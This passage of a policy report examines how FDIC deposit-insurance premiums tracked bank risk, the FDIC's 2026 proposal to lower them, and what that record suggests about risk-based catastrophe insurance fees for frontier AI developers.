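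With this method, a rise of one standard deviation in bad loans increased insured deposits by 4.7 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in the simple association. Flanagan and colleagues think the simple figure is too low because accounting data measure risk poorly and nationwide losses matter more for the value of insurance than losses at a single bank. The larger figure depends on the assumption that a bank's early choice of loans affected its later deposits only through bad loans. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, banks that specialized in property lending also tended to be in fast-growing areas. The comparison within counties reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because that comparison used provisions instead of the predicted share.

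### Deposits at banks that were about to fail

Flanagan and colleagues also followed 568 banks that failed between late 2000 and the end of 2023. Bad loans rose from almost none of the banks' lending four years before failure to about 10 percent just before they failed. Over the same period, insured deposits grew about 35 percent and total deposits about 33 percent. The extra interest the banks paid on one-year deposits rose from 11 basis points four years before failure to between 27 and 38 basis points in the second-to-last year.

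That is a serious problem for the insurer, because the fund's obligations grew by a third at the banks most likely to need it. It is weaker evidence about cause. Flanagan and colleagues argue that a bank close to failure has little chance to make new risky loans, so its bad loans must come from earlier decisions. But they also estimate that a risky loan typically takes two to four years to go bad, so deposits collected three or four years before a bank failed could have funded some of the loans that ruined it.

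Even if so, the bank paid little for the deposits relative to the risk. Only the order of events would differ. The bank would have used insured money to become risky, as the usual account of moral hazard predicts, and not just to survive after its loans went bad.

### What the market charged for the same risk

Flanagan and colleagues compared premiums with the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The yearly price of a swap on a bank's debt rises when investors think the bank has become more likely to fail. These prices were on average much higher than premiums, and they varied much more. Average premium rates stayed roughly constant in the years before the 2008 crisis. When they changed, it was usually because the FDIC had moved the whole schedule up or down, often to refill its fund.

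The gap between swap prices and premiums overstates how underpriced the insurance was. Swaps protect bondholders, who usually lose more than the deposit insurer when a bank fails, and their price includes a reward for bearing risk that the FDIC has chosen not to charge. The difference in how quickly the two changed is more informative. When a bank's condition worsened, bondholders wanted more compensation within days, while the FDIC might charge the same rate for months.

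Flanagan and colleagues take a range of 40 to 90 basis points for the subsidy, the amount by which the market value of the insurance exceeded the premium, from earlier work by Duffie and colleagues that allowed for the insurer's smaller losses. At a bank with insured deposits equal to 60 percent of its assets, a subsidy of 90 points is worth 0.54 percent of assets a year. If its capital is 10 percent of assets, that adds more than 5 percentage points to the owners' yearly return. The estimates date from 2002, when most banks paid nothing, so the subsidy has probably shrunk at many banks since.

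This evidence suggests that premiums still lag behind risk by enough to affect how banks fund themselves. But part of the result could have another cause. A risky bank that loses uninsured depositors has to replace their money, and insured depositors are the least likely to worry about the bank's risk. The bank might turn to them even if its premium were fair, though it would then pay more for the insurance.

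Flanagan and colleagues did not set out to test whether a steeper premium schedule reduces risk. Their main estimates combine years of flat premiums, years when most banks paid nothing, and years when rates ran from 7 to 77.5 basis points, so they don't show whether banks responded less once premiums rose more with risk. A bank's demand for insured deposits also doesn't show how much risk it would have taken with its loans if the insurance had cost more.

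### The proposal to lower premiums in 2026

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board proposed to lower premiums again. Under the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026), every starting rate would fall by 2 basis points for small banks and by 1 for large ones while the fund holds less than 2 percent of insured deposits. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the FDIC estimated that its proposals would reduce the industry's premiums by about $4 billion.

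The cut does not appear to have taken effect. The FDIC accepted comments until August 31, and there was no sign of a final rule by early December. On November 17, the board voted on a different proposal and on the fund's target for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026).

For most banks, the proposal would leave the difference between safe and risky banks as it is. The Kansas City Fed, one of the regional Federal Reserve banks, gives the figures for community banks that are not newly founded:

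| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest starting rate | 5 | 3 |
| Highest starting rate | 32 | 30 |
| Spread | 27 | 27 |
| Total premiums per year | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |

The safest bank's bill would fall by 40 percent and the riskiest bank's by about 6 percent, so the riskiest bank would pay ten times the lowest rate instead of about six times. But taking more risk would add the same dollar amount to a bank's bill as before.

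The proposal would also raise the line between small and large banks from $10 billion of assets to $30 billion, which would move 76 banks to the small-bank formula. That formula uses different measures of risk, so some of these banks' rates could rise or fall by more than the general cut.

Large banks could also earn a discount of up to 1 point by preparing for their own failure. They would get half a point for showing they can quickly supply the information a buyer would need, and another half for giving the FDIC access to certain systems or suppliers. This is a kind of risk-based pricing, because a failed bank that the FDIC can sell quickly should cost the fund less, but it gives the bank no reason to make safer loans.

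The cut would reverse all of the 2-point increase of 2023 for small banks and half of it for large ones. The FDIC had proposed that increase to bring the fund back to its legal minimum of 1.35 percent of insured deposits by September 2028, according to its *Amended Restoration Plan and Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments*. In a memo to its board, the FDIC (2022) added that a larger fund would be more likely to survive a wave of failures and gave 2 percent as its long-term goal. Chairman Travis Hill now says the fund has recovered enough to justify lower rates.

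Hess and Rhee recommend collecting more in good years so that the FDIC does not have to raise premiums in a crisis. Their results are a reason for caution about when to lower premiums. If the FDIC lowers them before the fund reaches 2 percent, it will have less money when many banks next fail, and a sudden increase like that of 2009 will be more likely.

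## What does this record imply for premiums charged to AI developers?

Several researchers have proposed that governments insure AI developers against catastrophes and charge riskier developers more. The bank record gives little reason to expect small differences in price to make these companies more careful. A developer may gain far more from moving fast than a bank gains from taking risk, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the right fee. Conditions attached to the insurance would probably reduce risk more than its price would, as Prompt Corrective Action probably did for weak banks.

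### The proposals

The proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A disaster involving one of these models could cost more than the developer owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay the full damages. Its owners have the same reason for risk-shifting as the owners of a bank with little capital.

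Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the US government insure developers directly. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Size here means effective compute, the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the method. The government would set the fees in three steps:

1. An agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
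2. Independent experts and the developers themselves estimate how likely each disaster is.
3. The agency turns these estimates into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

For example, if the survey estimate for the chance of a $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

Developers would want to report low risks, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If they predict on average that 10 percent of the group will answer "1 in 1,000", but 20 percent do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so the honest answer usually offers the best chance of a bonus. Trout would also consider ignoring a developer's own estimates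 when calculating its fee.

Trout contrasts this with the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for similar cover. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. But Trout's sample survey question has a similar weakness. It asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute, so a careful developer and a careless one would get the same risk estimate if they used the same amount. To reward care, the survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards.

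Most later proposals use private money to cover losses before the government's. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, suggests compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, uses nuclear accident insurance as its model. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident and the industry covers about $13 billion more, with the government as a backstop. The report suggests that, in return for a similar guarantee, AI companies might have to pay premiums, meet security requirements or disclose more about their work.

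*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, also favors this layered structure. It warns against authorizing the federal layer before loss data exist, because Congress would not know how large to make it.

Other proposals would rely on markets or on the developers themselves. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring the leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of catastrophe insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer they own together. He works for a company that insures AI systems, and he and two colleagues argued for a mutual again in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The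 interest buyers demand would serve as a market price for the risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan in which developers would share liability for damages that one of them could not pay, which would give them a reason to watch one another.

No current bill in Congress appears to include government insurance with risk-based fees. The three main bills as of early December would all create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for some harm to third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, according to Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

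### Would the range of fees be narrow again?

The FDIC kept its lowest premium high because it had to refill an empty fund, and most of the money had to come from its safest banks. An AI insurance program would start with no losses to recover. The fee Trout proposed in 2024 is in effect a tax on risk, so it doesn't have to raise a set amount, and a safe developer could pay very little.

That freedom would disappear if Congress set a revenue target. Suppose four of five equally large developers are in the safest category. Cutting each one's fee by $10 million would mean charging the fifth $40 million more. Trout would also spend the fees on safety research, and researchers who depended on that money might oppose lower fees for safe developers. A disaster would create a need for revenue too. In the nuclear scheme, operators pay for the industry's layer of coverage after an accident, so even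 the safest operators help pay for accidents caused by the most careless.

The FDIC's fear of pushing weak banks into failure applies less directly to AI developers. The FDIC has to pay when a bank fails, whereas a developer's bankruptcy need not involve a disaster. The government might still hesitate to charge a struggling developer the full price, because it wants competition or fears losing ground to China. Trout suggested in 2025 that smaller developers could carry less insurance, in proportion to their activity.

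A high fee might also backfire, as the premium surcharge did for weak banks in Calem and Rob's model. According to Trout, startups that are quickly using up their cash probably worry more about falling behind their rivals than about rare disasters. A high fee would use up their cash faster and might push them to release products sooner.

Lawmakers seem quite likely to limit fees again, this time for AI developers. From 1996 the law barred the FDIC from charging most banks while its fund was on target. An AI fund might go many years without paying a claim, and lawmakers could easily conclude that it had enough money. Trout recommends that the program expire unless lawmakers renew it, so that it adapts to changing needs. Each renewal would also give them a chance to lower the fees.

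Industry pressure is less likely to explain the narrow range of bank premiums, since most commenters on the spread wanted it wider. Safe AI developers might also favor large differences in premiums, but every developer would gain from a lower average premium. A few rich companies could also organize against the program more easily than thousands of banks could. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expects the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, but that he does not want it to write OpenAI's insurance policies (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

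### Setting fees without a record of losses

Fissel could estimate banks' risk from hundreds of failures, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and none has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these proposals would cover.

An insurer could learn very little about the risk from such a short record. Suppose five developers have each operated for three years without a disaster, and all faced the same yearly chance of one. Any yearly chance up to about 18 percent would be consistent with that record, by the usual 95 percent standard. For a disaster costing $20 billion, the expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to $3.6 billion a year per developer. Unlike the FDIC, an AI insurer would not know even roughly how much its premiums fell short of the differences in risk.

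Private insurers respond to this uncertainty by charging high premiums or refusing coverage. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars. He puts the annual premium at about 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million of this coverage unless policymakers intervened.

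Losses can be estimated before they happen. The US Treasury asks terrorism insurers each year what they would lose in a hypothetical attack, and AI Frontiers presents this as a model for AI. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers price common failures sooner than rare catastrophes. Trout's survey would collect knowledge that developers might not otherwise share.

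But the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty, and experts who answer honestly can still produce the wrong fee if most of them share a mistaken belief. Even if a developer's estimates of its own risk are left out, it could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating their risk. Trout expects independent experts to far outnumber developers, which would limit the damage, but he acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

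The small number of AI developers would also make it easier for an insurer to assess each one. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the US nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An AI insurer could study five companies in similar depth, while bank examiners had to cover more than ten thousand institutions. Unlike the FDIC, the insurer could also charge for a risk before a training run began.

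A fee on training, however, would not rise if the developer later skipped safety tests or gave the model access to sensitive systems. Some developers might also avoid the fee by training models just below the size threshold, much as thrifts replaced some of their deposits with borrowing that carried no premium.

If insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they can still charge according to the scale of a company's operations. Trout argues that even this crude price would discourage developers from deploying AI too widely or too soon. That may be right. However, as with a flat bank premium, a developer could pay less by scaling back its operations but not by making them safer at the same scale.

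### What a developer gains from speed

A higher fee deters a developer from a risky choice only if it exceeds what the choice would earn. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is about $110 million a day, so a fee difference of $100 million a year would equal about one day's revenue.

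Despite those sales, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. Whether a premium deters a developer from taking a risk depends on how much extra profit the developer expects from taking it, including profit in later years.

A hypothetical developer that also sells $110 million a day has a new model ready and can release it now or spend 30 days on more safety tests. The model would raise sales by a fifth, or $22 million a day, and half of that would be profit. Releasing it now instead of waiting would therefore add $330 million in profit. If the early release also won customers from rivals, it might add, say, another $500 million in later profit. The insurer charges a higher fee for a release without the extra tests.

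| Hypothetical example | Early sales only | Early sales and customers won from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the tests | $330 million | $830 million |
| Does an extra fee of $100 million deter it? | No | No |
| Does an extra fee of $500 million deter it? | Yes | No |
| Extra fee needed if the insurer always knows who skipped the tests | over $330 million | over $830 million |
| Extra fee needed if the insurer makes mistakes | over $825 million | over $2.1 billion |

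The last row uses the error rates from the earlier bank example. With those rates, skipping the tests raises the chance of paying the extra fee only from 10 to 50 percent, so the fee has to be two and a half times as large.

These results depend on the invented figures. If the tests took nine days and the early release won no lasting customers, skipping them would earn $99 million, and an extra fee of $100 million would be just enough to outweigh that gain. Private insurers' prices, at 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered, are a rough guide to a realistic fee. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or less than two days of this developer's sales. The difference between the lowest and highest price would be $80 million.

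In 2024 Trout focused on developers' inability to pay for a disaster, but by 2025 he thought the race for market share mattered more. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, but a $100 million fee is a far weaker incentive than either of those requirements.

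### Why small differences might still work

Shoukry thought that small differences in premiums might be enough to discourage risk-taking by banks, because riskier banks did not clearly earn more. If neglecting safety also earns AI developers little, a small fee could be enough to discourage it too.

Some safety work does pay for itself. A model that invents fewer facts is more useful, so Trout expects competition to make developers reduce such errors. Where the gains from speed and safety are nearly equal, even a small fee could change a developer's decision. He expects competition to do much less to reduce catastrophic risks, because customers rarely see the benefit of preventing an unlikely disaster.

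Small premium differences may also have worked for banks because higher premiums came with closer supervision. Premiums for AI developers could work similarly if developers in a worse category also faced more inspections or had to delay releases, though most of the deterrence would then come from the inspections and delays.

It might also help if the government published each AI developer's fee, which the FDIC did not do for banks. Business customers might then avoid the riskiest developer, and the lost sales could cost it more than the fee.

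### Could conditions do what price cannot?

An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that does not take certain precautions. In the example, it could require 30 days of tests before release. If the law prohibited releasing a model without cover, the developer would gain nothing by skipping the tests. The insurer would not need to know whether the early release was worth $330 million or $830 million.

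Insurers already use such conditions. Many cyber insurers require customers to confirm each login with a second proof of identity. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by US nuclear operators, covers only members of an industry body that inspects their plants. The operators set up both organizations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That accident happened even though they already had liability insurance from an insurer that made some effort to monitor them. Regulators could also revoke a plant's license, so insurance was never the only pressure on operators.

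For AI, the insurer would first have to know which precautions prevent catastrophes. Requiring a second proof of identity at login is known to stop many break-ins, but there is much less evidence about what would prevent an AI disaster. A fixed list of precautions also gives developers no reason to do more than the list requires. A fee on the remaining risk could give them a reason, if the insurer could measure that risk.

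Someone also has to check that developers comply. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. CSIS replies that the government could license the inspectors and bar them from owning shares in the companies they inspect.

The threat to refuse cover must be believable too. Officials who hesitate to charge a leading developer a high fee may hesitate even more to stop it from releasing a model. Prompt Corrective Action reduced this problem for banks by setting the consequences in advance. An AI law could specify which test results or security failures would suspend a developer's cover.

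Penalties for breaking the conditions would have to be large. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, relies on licensed inspectors and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to CSIS. A $1 million fine would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's daily sales.

If cover were compulsory and only the government offered it, refusing to cover a developer would amount to banning its work. The government could impose the same conditions through a license, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, without promising to pay for disasters. Insurance would also compensate victims, but it could add moral hazard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that government-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits. Trout argues on LawAI's blog that insurance can still reduce harm overall where companies had too little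 reason to be careful before they were insured.

Having private money cover losses first would limit the moral hazard. But a first layer of $500 million, as in the nuclear scheme, is less than five days of OpenAI's sales, and insurers would pay most of it. The industry's shared layer would matter more to developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, according to CSIS. A pool that size would give each developer a much larger stake in how carefully the others work.
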